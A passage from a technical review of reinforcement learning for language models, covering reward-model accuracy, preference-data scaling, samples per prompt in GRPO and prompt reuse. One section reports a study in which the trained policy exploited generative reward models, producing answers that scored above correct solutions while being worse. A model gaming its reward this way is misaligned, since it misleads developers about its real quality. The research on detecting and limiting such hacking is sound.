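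There is a theoretical reason to expect a gap between accuracy and training value. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that RL is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the answers that the policy is likely to write. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is across the starting policy's own answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts. Cutting the variance to a thousandth would raise this minimum time tenfold.

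Suppose a policy almost always writes one of two answers, a good one and a bad one. One reward model ranks every possible answer correctly but scores these two 0.51 and 0.50. Another scores them 1 and 0 but misranks thousands of answers that the policy almost never writes. The second is far less accurate across all possible answers, yet it trains the policy much more strongly toward the good answer. Its mistakes would matter only if training made those rare answers common.

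The theorem concerns training speed, so a perfectly accurate reward model could still produce the better policy if training runs long enough. Parts of the theory assume a simplified policy in which each answer has its own adjustable probability, but experiments with policy-gradient training of language models up to 8B parameters agreed with the predictions. In some of these experiments, training on a high-variance proxy produced a better policy than training on the true reward.

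The theory also implies that no single reward model is best for every policy, since the variance depends on which answers the policy tends to write. Consistent with this, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that policies trained with PPO could do significantly worse when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, even if the reward model scored well on the benchmark. In most of the benchmark's categories, a reward model has to pick the best of four answers, and scores tracked best-of-N results more closely than PPO results.

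Other studies disagree about how well static tests predict training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that accuracy was the best type of predictor, and its tests had a 77% correlation with human preferences for the trained policies. By contrast, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can judge answers for particular users, the best benchmark's ranking of reward models had a correlation of only 0.37 with their ranking after PPO, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for the two older benchmarks it tested.

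In Wang and colleagues' experience, reward models with low scores on the original RewardBench usually trained poor policies, but the highest-scoring one did not always train the best. Their reward models, in four sizes, scored 92.0, 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2, too close together to reveal much about weaknesses such as a preference for long answers. The earlier findings could therefore fit together if accuracy is useful for rejecting bad reward models, but choosing among good ones requires short training runs with the intended policy.

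### The amount and variety of preference data

The size of a reward model can matter less than its starting model and its data. An 8B Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 had the best score on RewardBench 2, at 84.1. Another 8B Skywork model, built on Qwen3, scored 78.4. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B, which scored 72.8 and 76.1. The ninefold increase in size therefore made less difference (3.3 points) than the choice of starting model did in the Skywork series (5.7 points). These static scores have the limits described above.

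Hou and colleagues tested whether it is better to label more questions or more solutions to each question. They had about 11,000 math questions, with labels for whether each solution was correct. In one series, they used all the questions and increased the solutions per question from 5 to 40. In the other, they kept 40 solutions per question and increased the questions from one eighth of the set to all of it. Five solutions to every question and 40 solutions to one eighth of the questions both come to about 55,000 labeled solutions, so the two series can be compared at that size.

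More questions worked better at every size. The advantage was larger when the reward model chose from 64 answers than from 4, and performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions. The researchers measured this with best-of-N sampling on mathematics problems and did not train policies with these reward models. The labels were judgments of correctness, so the result may not carry over to human preferences about chat.

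Hou and colleagues also trained reward models on labels for the individual steps of mathematics solutions. These models chose better answers to mathematics problems than models trained only on final answers, but their results on science and programming were inconsistent. The step labels covered only mathematics, and the researchers used ordinary reward models for all policy training.

Training reward models first on very large preference datasets has had mixed results. *WorldPM* reports that initial training on 15 million comparisons improved results by more than 5% on many tests after further training on datasets of 7,000 to 800,000 comparisons. When Wang and colleagues started their 72B reward model from the *WorldPM* model, it improved faster at first than one started from an ordinary chat model, but ended slightly lower on RewardBench, at 94.1 compared with 95.2. The earlier training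 may be unnecessary when there is enough good data for the final task.

### A scaling law for preference data

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of pairwise comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL budget, the largest average KL divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows.

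The argument models training as selection from a huge set of possible answers whose qualities follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and they give no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of those 2M answers, which, if they are randomly drawn, is about σ√(2 log(2M)) above average. A KL budget of K separately limits the gain to σ√(2K), because a policy that stays close to its starting point cannot concentrate on the best answers, and the smaller of the two limits applies.

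If the KL budget K is smaller than log M, where M is the number of comparisons, more comparisons bring no further gain. If K is larger, more optimization doesn't help. K should therefore grow with log M, by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in comparisons. When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

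This law levels off where Gao and colleagues' law turns down. The theory allows for an ideal reward model that gives an average score to answers it has no information about, so it does not push the policy toward unfamiliar answers. Real reward models can give such answers high scores by mistake. The formula is therefore best read as a limit on the peak and does not describe the decline that follows.

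To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70B reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts instead of training policies, then used the proxies' scores to select answers with best-of-N or to give high-scoring answers more weight. The weighting approximates the ideal result of RL with a KL penalty. They recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy achieved.

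For the 0.6B proxy and best-of-N, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80% for a curve based on √M and 57% for a straight line in M. The pattern persisted when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. These results are good evidence that returns to preference data diminish roughly logarithmically.

These results are weaker evidence for the square root. A curve based on log M itself explained 99.0% of the variation for the same proxy, and with noisy labels it fitted the 0.6B results slightly better than the square root did. The square root had a statistically significant advantage only for the larger proxies with clean labels. The main experiment varied only M, so it did not directly test the predicted switch between being limited by data and being limited by the KL budget.

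The study also did not separate the amount of data from its variety. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger datasets had more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that the gains would have been smaller if all the added comparisons had come from the same few prompts.

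## More prompts, more samples per prompt or more steps

After choosing a policy, a reward and a budget of rollouts, a developer still has to divide the budget among updates, prompts per update and samples per prompt. About a million rollouts is enough for 1,000 updates with 64 prompts and 16 samples per prompt, 1,000 updates with 16 prompts and 64 samples per prompt, or 250 updates with 64 of each. Published recommendations for n, the number of samples per prompt, range from one to several hundred. The studies compared here use the same n for every prompt in a run, although some newer methods vary n between prompts.

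### The case for more prompts

Each update follows an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's weights to raise the expected reward. The estimate is noisy because it comes from only some of the prompts and only some of the answers the policy could have given. Suppose that the policy's exact expected reward on each prompt were available for free as a baseline. With P prompts in the batch, the variance of the estimate would be

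(between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance / n) / P

The between-prompt variance measures how much the ideal gradient differs from one prompt to another. The within-prompt variance measures how much the gradient differs between answers to the same prompt. If the batch has N answers in total, P equals N / n, and the formula becomes

(n × between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance) / N

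For a fixed batch of N answers, sampling more answers per prompt can only increase the variance of the gradient estimate. A second answer to the same prompt gives the policy less information than an answer to a new prompt, so the best choice is one answer to each of N prompts.

### Groups that teach nothing

GRPO has no free baseline. It uses the group's average instead, so it learns nothing from groups that are all right or all wrong. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

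1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

If each sample has a 5% chance of being right, only 19% of groups of four contain both right and wrong answers, compared with 56% of groups of 16 and 96% of groups of 64. In *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026), most groups of eight were all right or all wrong. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) tested a method for getting a training signal from such groups when training robot policies, with 512 rollouts per update. The method helped most with groups of eight and made almost no difference with groups of 32, where fewer groups had identical outcomes.

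Smaller groups allow more prompts for a fixed number of rollouts, so these percentages don't show by themselves whether small groups are wasteful. The table shows the expected number of prompts that give a signal when an update has 1,024 rollouts.

| Chance of solving each prompt | n = 4 (256 prompts) | n = 16 (64 prompts) | n = 64 (16 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 47 | 36 | 15 |
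| 50% | 224 | 64 | 16 |

Small groups yield at least as many useful prompts as large ones at every level of difficulty. At p = 0.05, about 51 of the 1,024 answers are correct whatever n is, and larger groups only concentrate them on fewer prompts. Avoiding wasted groups is therefore not enough reason to use a large n when there are plenty of prompts. It matters more when prompts are scarce and the policy has to learn as much as possible from each one.

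### The cost of estimating the baseline

The stronger argument for larger groups is that a baseline estimated from a few answers is imprecise. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, derived the exact error for a simplified GRPO that compares each answer with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. For a fixed batch of N answers, the mean squared error of the gradient is

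(c₁ × n + c₂ + c₃ / (n − 1)) / N

Here c₁ is the between-prompt variance and c₂ is the within-prompt variance, as in the earlier formula. The new term, with c₃, is the noise from estimating the baseline, and it shrinks as the group grows. The error is smallest at

n = 1 + √(c₃ / c₁)

Gong and colleagues measured these quantities partway through training on five tasks with verifiable rewards. They used a 7B policy for DAPO-Math-17k, a set of math problems, and a 1.5B policy for the other four tasks. The table shows how much larger the error would be at other values of n, calculated from their measurements with the formula.

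| Task | Best n | Extra error at n = 4 | Extra error at n = 16 | Extra error at n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converting number bases | 3.6 | under 1% | 74% | 420% |
| Decimal arithmetic | 6.3 | 5% | 16% | 134% |
| Prime factorization | 7.4 | 7% | 8% | 87% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 18.1 | 19% | under 1% | 10% |
| DAPO-Math-17k | 23.5 | 21% | 1% | 4% |

On the two ordinary mathematics datasets, prompts vary little compared with the noise between answers, so fairly large groups of samples per prompt increase the error only slightly. The error also changes slowly around its minimum, so anything from 8 to 64 samples per prompt comes within about 10% of the best value. On the synthetic tasks, prompts vary more relative to that noise, and 64 samples per prompt would be a poor choice.

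The measurements cover only the weights in the last four of the policy's 28 layers. The ratio also changes during training, and the best n was often larger at the very start than later. Gong and colleagues therefore re-estimated it every 25 to 50 updates. The resulting policies beat ones trained with a constant n, and training took only modestly longer.

An earlier version of this theory, in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026), implies that the best n depends on the data and the model but not on the training budget or the number of updates. If so, a developer could find the best n in a short run and use it in a long one. The proof assumes that training cannot get stuck at a policy worse than the best one available, which is doubtful when a single policy must learn thousands of different problems.

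### When a prompt costs more than an answer

A theory of RLHF with learned rewards favors prompts even more strongly. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bounded the error in estimating a policy's average score from a sample of P prompts with n answers each. The part of the bound that comes from sampling is proportional to

1 / √P + 1 / √(P × n)

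If every rollout takes the same compute, the budget fixes P × n and therefore the second term. The first term shrinks as P grows, so the best choice is one sample per prompt (n = 1).

The answer changes if processing a new prompt is expensive. A language model can process a prompt once, store the result and reuse it for every answer. Taking this into account, Tang and colleagues found that the best n is

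(cost of processing the prompt / cost of generating one answer)^(2/3)

or one, if that is larger. For 16 samples per prompt to be worthwhile, processing the prompt would have to cost 64 times as much as generating an answer. With a short mathematics problem and a long chain of reasoning, the prompt costs far less than the answer, and the rule gives n = 1. It could give a larger n for tasks with a long document and a short reply. If cost is proportional to length, a 50,000-token document with 500-token answers would call for about 21 samples.

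The two-thirds power comes from a worst-case bound that doesn't distinguish variation across prompts from variation across answers. When Tang and colleagues separated the two, the best n became the square root of the cost ratio multiplied by the ratio of answer variance to prompt variance.

Both rules describe how accurately a sample measures a policy's score, not how the policy learns. They also ignore the need for a baseline. PPO can train with one sample per prompt because its critic supplies the baseline, but GRPO, which has no critic, would learn nothing. The theory is a good reason not to use fewer prompts in order to draw more samples from each, unless the extra samples bring some other benefit, but it can't be used to choose n for GRPO.

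### The IsoCompute experiments

The *IsoCompute Playbook*, the largest experimental study of the question, found that the best number of samples per prompt, n, grows with the compute budget. Cheng, Xie and colleagues used GRPO with verifiable mathematics rewards, running most of their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and repeating some with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct.

The experiments used two training sets, chosen by how often the Qwen2.5 model solved each problem before RL. The easy set had 6,000 problems that it solved 30% to 60% of the time, and the hard set had 5,000 that it solved at most once in 16 attempts. The runs used 8 to 2,048 samples per prompt (n) and 32 to 1,024 prompts per batch. Hardware limited each update to 65,536 answers for the easy set and 16,384 for the hard set.

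Larger batches usually need a higher learning rate. In a preliminary test, scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size worked better than keeping it constant or scaling it linearly. The researchers used the square-root rule throughout, so that runs with small and large n each had a reasonable learning rate.

In the main comparison, every batch had 32 prompts. For each number of samples per prompt, n, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to validation performance against total rollouts, then checked which curve was highest at each budget. Runs with a larger n improved more slowly at first but kept improving for longer. The best n therefore rose with the budget, at first in nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes, and then leveled off. On the easy set, it leveled off at 512, and 2,048 samples per prompt did no better.

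Much of this pattern follows from the number of updates. With 32 prompts per batch, a million rollouts allow about 3,900 updates at n = 8 but only 61 at n = 512. Sixty-one updates are too few for the policy to change much, however precise each one is. With ten times as many rollouts, the run with n = 512 gets 610 updates, and the added precision starts to help. The theory from Zhou and colleagues does not capture this trade-off because it compares ways of filling a batch of fixed size.

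On the hard set, the best n also rose with the budget but leveled off at a lower value, and n = 512 gave worse final performance than smaller groups. More attempts make rare successes easier to find, but Cheng, Xie and colleagues argue that a large n uses many rollouts on problems the policy still cannot solve. A smaller n allows more updates on the problems it already solves occasionally.

Measuring compute in generated tokens instead of rollouts gave almost the same curve. Larger n also led to higher scores on AIME 2024, which was not part of the training data, and beat n = 8 at high budgets for the other two models. The best n varied, however. On easy problems, the validation scores of both other models leveled off or fell at n = 128, so a developer could not simply copy the value of 512.

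### Separating group size from batch size

When the number of prompts stays at 32, raising n from 8 to 512 also makes the batch 64 times as large. The apparent benefit of more samples per prompt could come from the bigger batches. Khatri and colleagues saw a very similar pattern when they increased the batch size, with slower progress at first and a higher ceiling later.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues also varied the two quantities separately:

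| Training set | Change in validation reward from varying n | Change from varying prompts per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9.2% | 1.9% |
| Hard | 3.1% | 2.2% |

Adding prompts enlarges the batch just as adding samples per prompt does, but it made little difference on the easy set, so batch size alone cannot explain why using many samples per prompt helps on easy problems. On the hard set, the effects of adding prompts and adding samples are too similar to tell apart. The validation scores came from four answers to each of 300 problems, which gives a sampling error of up to about 1.4 percentage points.

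The researchers also fixed the total batch at sizes such as 8,192 answers and varied how they filled it. On the easy set, more prompts worked better in short runs, and more samples per prompt worked better in long ones. They suggest that large batches of prompts lead to overfitting when a long run repeats the same problems many times. On the hard set, the best number of samples per prompt rose and fell irregularly with the number of updates. They suggest that the policy first needs enough samples to get any signal, then enough different problems to avoid overfitting the few it can solve, and later more samples again. This explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the results, which were noisy.

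The number of samples per prompt, n, still had the most influence when all three quantities (prompts per batch, samples per prompt and update steps) were optimized together. The recommendation is to choose n based on the compute budget, use the fewest prompts per batch that train stably, and use the remaining compute for more updates. The minimum number of prompts is higher for hard problems than for easy ones.

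### Interference between problems

The importance of n is a puzzle for the simplest theory of policy-gradient learning. For a policy that learns only one problem, Cheng, Xie and colleagues show that the gap between its performance and the best possible performance after M updates is at most about

a / (n × M) + b / M

where a and b are constants and a is much larger than b. For a fixed number of rollouts, n × M is constant, so only the second term can change, and it is smallest when M is as large as possible. The theory therefore favors many small updates.

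The researchers attribute the difference in practice to interference, in which an update that helps with one problem makes the policy worse at another. To look for it, they compared success rates on individual training problems after runs with n = 8 and n = 128 that used the same number of rollouts. On the easy set, after the n = 8 run, the policy solved many problems almost every time and others almost never, even though the starting model had solved each at least 30% of the time. Progress was more even with n = 128. On the hard set, n = 128 left fewer problems completely unsolved, while n = 8 produced larger improvements on fewer problems.

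The collapse on problems the model could once solve is good evidence that training on many problems can do harm. There is weaker evidence that a larger n directly prevents this harm. The run with n = 128 had batches 16 times as large, a learning rate four times as high and one sixteenth as many updates, and any of these could have made progress more even. A more direct test would measure how an update on one problem changes the success rate on others, at several values of n.

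The gains at large n do not seem to come from a more precise baseline. The researchers compared runs with 256 and 64 samples per prompt, and a third run that calculated the baseline from 256 samples but trained on only 64 of them. The third run did about as well as the 64-sample run, and the full 256-sample run did best. This fits the noise formula. With the GSM8K measurements, estimating the baseline accounts for only about 1% of the error at n = 64, so a more precise baseline could improve little. The share is 23% at n = 4, but the experiment did not test groups that small.

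Larger groups also tended to do better with PPO, which has a critic, and with the CISPO loss. With PPO on hard problems, larger groups did consistently better for the same number of rollouts. On easy problems, results differed less among the larger values of n. The researchers did not retune the settings for each algorithm, so these runs show only that the general trend is not specific to GRPO.

### The best group size depends on the metric

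A developer who wants reliable answers may need a different n from one who wants at least one good answer in several attempts. Cheng, Xie and colleagues measured reliability with worst@4, the share of problems for which all four answers are correct, and the second goal with best@4 (the same as pass@4), the share for which at least one of the four is correct.

On the easy set, the best number of samples per prompt (n) was larger for worst@4, which measures consistency, than for best@4, which measures coverage. The policy could already find a correct answer to most of these problems, and the extra samples made it more consistent. The order reversed on the hard set, where larger groups helped the policy solve more problems at least once, while smaller groups were better for consistency. This split was clearest on problems that the starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, where n = 256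 gave better coverage than n = 64 but could do worse on consistency.

*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a similar dependence on the metric for a different RL method. It trained a 1.7B policy for 8,000 updates with 4, 8 or 16 samples per prompt. Going from 4 to 16 raised pass@1 by 0.4 points, from 46.5 to 46.9, but raised pass@32 by 1.9 points, from 73.2 to 75.1, so someone looking only at pass@1 could miss most of the benefit. The experiment does not show that 16 samples per prompt is a better use of a fixed budget, because each update with 16 used four times as many answers as with 4, and there was only one training run per setting.

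### Experiments where more samples added little

Khatri and colleagues tried 8, 16, 24 and 32 samples per prompt and adjusted the number of prompts to keep the total batch the same. Their standard batch of 768 samples ranged from 96 prompts with 8 samples each to 24 prompts with 32. The ceiling and speed of the fitted curves hardly changed. The researchers think clearer differences might appear with batches of 2,000 or more.

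*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* compared 5 and 64 samples per prompt when training a 1B policy on grade-school mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. One set of 10,000 problems was relatively easy for the starting model, which solved them in at least 16 of 64 attempts, and another was hard, with at most 8 successes in 64. Peak scores were similar with 5 and 64 samples on both sets. The policy learned more from each problem with 64 samples, but it reached comparable accuracy with much less compute when it used 5. This advantage was largest for pass@8 on the hard set. It shrank as training went on, and the 64-sample runs eventually caught up or moved slightly ahead.

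That last result fits poorly with the claim that hard problems need large groups to improve coverage. However, both runs used the same learning rate, even though the batch was almost 13 times as large with n = 64. Under the square-root rule, the learning rate for n = 64 would have been about 3.6 times as high. At the lower rate, each of its compute-heavy updates probably moved the policy less than it could have, which would make n = 64 look less efficient than it is.

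Hou and colleagues used a learned reward and found that returns diminished at even smaller group sizes. They trained a 9B policy using PPO with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 samples per prompt. Most of the improvement came between 1 and 4 samples, and mathematics and coding scores rose more slowly after that. Scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, showed no consistent trend. Scores on AlignBench, their test of general chat quality, dropped significantly at 16 samples.

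Hou and colleagues increased the batch size along with n, the number of samples per prompt, so that every run made the same number of updates. The run with 16 samples therefore generated 16 times as many answers as the run with one, but it did only slightly better than the runs with 4 or 8. They recommend 4 or 8 as the efficient choice. The experiment does not show how the runs with fewer samples per prompt would have done with the same total number of answers, generated through more prompts or more updates.

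### Groups of 512

The strongest case for very large groups comes from the BroRL experiment, in which Liu and colleagues revived a 1.5B policy that had stopped improving after 3,000 updates with n = 16. The total number of rollouts allows a fairer comparison than the number of updates:

| Continued training | Rollouts generated | Hours | Mathematics | Coding | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
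| n = 16, 535 updates | 10.4 million | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| n = 512, 107 updates | 11.2 million | 98 | 62.6 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| n = 512, 191 updates | 20.0 million | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

With nearly the same number of rollouts, the run with n = 512 scored 0.6 to 1.3 points higher than the run with n = 16 and took about a quarter less time. Part of the saving came from generating many answers to the same prompt at once, which makes better use of the processors. The system produced 72 answers per second instead of 37. More of the answers were also useful. After the researchers discarded groups that were all right or all wrong, 62% of answers remained at n = 512, compared with 41% at n = 16.

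A count of rollouts does not capture these savings, which depend on the hardware. A system that already keeps its processors busy with many different prompts would gain less from larger groups.

Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for large groups. An update raises the probability of the correct answers in the group and lowers that of the wrong ones. Because probabilities must add up to one, the update also shifts the probabilities of answers outside the group, and correct ones among them can become less likely. Larger groups reduce this risk because they miss fewer correct answers. A correct answer that the model gives 1% of the time is missing from 85% of groups of 16, but from only 0.6% of groups of 512.

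The derivation covers a single update and treats each answer as one token. In the simulations, larger groups sped up learning and eventually stopped any correct answer from losing probability. But every simulation ran for 1,000 updates, so the larger groups also used far more samples. The theory and simulations support a benefit per update, but they don't establish one per sample.

The experiment with the real policy has a similar weakness. Each update used 128 prompts with 512 samples each instead of 512 prompts with 16, so the batch was eight times as large. A run with 4,096 prompts and 16 samples per prompt would have matched that batch size and could have shown whether the policy needed larger groups or only larger batches. Liu and colleagues also tested no values between 16 and 512, so groups much smaller than 512 might have been enough.

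### Why the results differ

Khatri and colleagues found no effect because of the range of n they tested. With the measurements from GSM8K and DAPO-Math-17k, the noise formula predicts an error within about 6% of the minimum for every n from 8 to 32. A test across that range should find little difference, and its result is almost no evidence about n = 512. A small budget is a less likely explanation, since the study's runs lasted thousands of GPU-hours.

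The best number of samples per prompt, n, also depends on what the researchers held constant. If the number of prompts is fixed, a larger n makes each update more precise, but the budget allows fewer updates. If the batch size is fixed, a larger n leaves room for fewer prompts. The best n can therefore be much higher with a fixed number of prompts than with a fixed batch, and both values can be correct for their own purpose. Based on the GSM8K measurements, an update with a fixed batch would be 2.4 times as noisy at n = 512 as at n = 18. With the number of prompts fixed at 32, raising n from 16 to 512 would make the update about 14 times less noisy but require 32 times as many samples.

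Differences in compute budget explain some of the disagreement over small groups. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, five samples per prompt had an early advantage, which fits the finding that small groups are best when compute is limited. The similar peaks for small and large groups fit less well, because the study trained until performance stopped improving, and larger groups should have done better by then. They may not have because the study did not adjust the learning rate. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) compared methods for selecting prompts and found that tuning the learning rate, or changing the mix of prompts and samples in a batch, could change which method looked better.

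Neither noise nor budget explains why the number of samples per prompt (n) mattered so much more than the number of prompts on the easy IsoCompute problems, even in batches of the same size. Under the noise formula, adding prompts helps more once groups reach a moderate size, and there is no reason for the best n to rise with the length of the run. If anything, Gong and colleagues found that the best n fell after the start of training. Interference and overfitting remain the main candidate explanations.

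The type of reward probably explains part of Hou and colleagues' result, but it cannot explain the disagreements among the studies of mathematics with automatic checks. A reward model can usually rank even bad answers, so the argument about wasted groups mostly doesn't apply. More samples also cannot correct a reward model's mistakes. In Tang and colleagues' bound, the error caused by an inaccurate reward model does not shrink with more prompts or more samples. Hou and colleagues found that the reward rose faster with more samples per prompt, so earlier over-optimization could explain the fall in chat quality at n = 16.

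That explanation is untested, because the larger groups also used more rollouts and larger batches. All the evidence for using hundreds of samples per prompt comes from experiments with verifiable rewards, not learned ones. A developer using human preferences would need to check a gold score before relying on that evidence.

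## Number, variety and reuse of training prompts

A developer can only fill large batches for thousands of updates with enough prompts, and prompts with known answers can be scarce. A run can use the same prompt more than once, so

prompts per batch × update steps = distinct prompts × passes

A run of 1,000 updates with 50 prompts per batch uses 50,000 prompts, counting repeats. The developer could use 50,000 different prompts once each, or 2,000 prompts 25 times each.

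### 200,000 prompts and a flat benchmark

When Hou and colleagues trained their 9B policy on more than 200,000 prompts, the reward kept rising, but scores on MATH and LiveCodeBench soon almost stopped improving. At 1,024 prompts per round, one pass through 200,000 prompts takes about 195 rounds. The benchmark curves average several runs with different reward models and numbers of samples, so the pattern is unlikely to come from one unlucky run. The researchers recommend training the policy on a moderate number of high-quality prompts and the reward model on as many varied prompts as possible.

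The number of prompts and the number of updates grow together within a run, so the flat curve does not show that the prompts limited performance. The later prompts may have added little to what the policy had already learned from the earlier ones. Alternatively, the reward model may have rewarded something other than correct answers, or the policy may have been near the limit of what a 9B model can do.

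A hard limit on the gains from RLHF looks unlikely. Using the reward model to pick the best of N sampled answers improved accuracy much more than PPO training with N samples per prompt, so the policy could already write better answers than it usually gave. Training the same policy with a larger reward model also improved its reasoning scores.

The rising reward suggests that the policy was still learning something from the prompts. It may have been learning to exploit the reward model's mistakes. But much of the data was general chat, so it may also have been learning to write better chat answers, which MATH and LiveCodeBench don't measure. A flawed reward is the most likely of the three explanations, but the run can't confirm it. A direct test would be to train on the same mathematics and coding prompts with an automatic check of the answers, and separately to repeat a small subset of the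 prompts for the same number of updates.

### Five million more prompts

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) found a similar plateau and examined the model's answers. They trained policies of about 25B and 150B parameters with PPO. They began with 1 million prompts covering mathematics, coding, creative writing and other tasks, then added 5 million new ones, mostly from open sources. The 25B policy's overall test score was 37.7 both with and without the new prompts. With them, performance peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined.

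The researchers blame two bottlenecks: reward hacking, in which the policy learns patterns of wording that score well without improving the answer, and a steady loss of variety in the policy's answers.

Different prompts used different kinds of reward, and some were much easier to exploit than others:

| Reward | How it scores an answer | How long test scores improved |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic verifier | Checks correctness directly, for example by running code | Throughout training |
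| Generative reward model with a known answer | Compares the answer with a correct solution | Until about step 2,800 |
| Generative reward model without a known answer | Compares the answer with the best of several SFT answers | Until about step 2,100, then declined |

A conventional reward model picked the SFT answers used for comparison. It was about as easy to exploit as the generative reward model without a known answer. Each reward scored different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference between the rewards.

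The generative reward model gives a score of 0.5 when an answer is as good as the one it is compared with. The policy scored above 0.5 on about 90% of the new prompts, apparently beating correct solutions and carefully selected SFT answers. When the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse than the answers they had supposedly beaten. Reward hacking was more common and more severe at higher scores.

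They therefore kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between subjects, and added these to the original million. They call this method Pre-PPO. To save compute, they selected the prompts with the 25B policy and reused the selection for the 150B one. They also changed the order of training, starting with coding prompts alone, then adding mathematics and finally everything else. This let the policy learn from the most reliable rewards before it began to exploit the least reliable ones.

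| Policy and test set | Original prompts | Selected prompts and new order |
|---|---|---|
| 25B, first test set | 37.7 | 38.8 |
| 25B, harder test set | 23.9 | 25.1 |
| 150B, first test set | 49.7 | 50.8 |
| 150B, harder test set | 34.0 | 35.4 |

The improvement was about the same at both sizes. For the 150B policy, the largest gains were 3.9 points in science and mathematics on the harder test set and 3.2 points in coding on the first. Human evaluators also preferred the new version, giving the 150B policy an overall score of 67.6, up from 64.4 (p = 0.01). The researchers used the first test set to choose the best checkpoint from each run, so the harder set gives a fairer comparison, though the two sets share some prompts.

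Most of the gain came from selecting prompts. On the harder test set, selection alone raised the 150B policy's score by 1.1 points, and the new training order added 0.3. For the 25B policy, selection made little difference in the first 2,000 steps. After that, the policy trained on the selected prompts kept improving, while the one trained on the original prompts leveled off. This timing fits the idea that the selected prompts were harder to exploit.

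Raising the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% made performance worse. Shen, Liu and colleagues conclude that good prompts are scarce. But if the extra prompts were the next ones in the ranking, they had higher scores and were probably easier to exploit. The experiment would then show the effect of adding worse prompts, not just more prompts. Performance improved slightly when the researchers put the rejected mathematics and logic prompts back in, so most of the harm probably came from prompts with no known answer.

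The evidence for the second bottleneck, loss of variety, is weaker. The new recipe made answers more varied in creative writing but less varied in mathematics and coding, where performance improved most. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, runs with 768 and 2,048 answers per update lost variety at almost the same rate per step, yet the larger batches led to much better results. Falling variety alone therefore predicts performance poorly.

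### Why repeating prompts does less harm in RL

In supervised fine-tuning, every pass shows the model the same example answers, so it can reduce its training error by memorizing them. In RL, the policy writes new answers each time it gets a prompt, and its only feedback is their scores. A pass-or-fail score contains at most one bit of information, whereas a 1,000-token example answer contains about 500 bits the model could memorize, assuming half a bit per token that it couldn't predict. The policy also makes different mistakes as it improves, so it can still learn from prompts it has already seen.

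Tan and colleagues tested how often training problems can be reused in mathematics training with verifiable rewards. They fixed the total number of problems in a run, counting repeats, and reached that total by repeating random subsets of different sizes. Up to 25 passes, repetition did not significantly increase the final error rate. With 100 passes, the policy clearly overfitted and did worse on new problems. For a total of 50,000 problems, about the size of their full set, 25 passes would require 2,000 different problems and 100 passes would require 500.

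The error rate varied between repeated runs of the study's 7B base model, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so a small loss from repetition could have gone unnoticed. Problem order also differed with the number of passes, because each pass went from easy problems to hard ones. A run with 25 passes kept returning to easy problems, while a run with one pass used them only at the start.

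The longest run by Khatri and colleagues also reused its training problems. Each update used 2,048 answers, 16 per problem, so the 7,400 updates were equivalent to about 18 passes through the 52,000 problems. Performance on held-out problems kept rising. The hardest problems probably came up more than 18 times, because the recipe dropped problems once the policy could solve them reliably.

Some gains need very few prompts. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO for 15 passes over 5,000 prompts, sampling one answer per prompt in each pass. In one run, the prompts were questions from many academic subjects, and a small model checked each final answer against the known one. The trained policy scored 77.6% on MATH500. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained on 46 times as many prompts from the same source, scored 77.0%.

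The larger set may have helped with harder questions. General-Reasoner-4B scored higher on AIME (16.1% to 12.1%) and GPQA (50.0% to 38.9%), although its training recipe also differed.

The number of prompts seems to matter more for chat than for mathematics and coding. When Yin and colleagues trained with a reward model, adding chat prompts kept raising scores for open-ended conversation, while 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gains in mathematics and coding. The larger sets also received proportionally more updates, so longer training may explain some of the rise. These sets were far smaller than the one Hou and colleagues used, so chat quality could still level off with more prompts.

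### When repetition stops working

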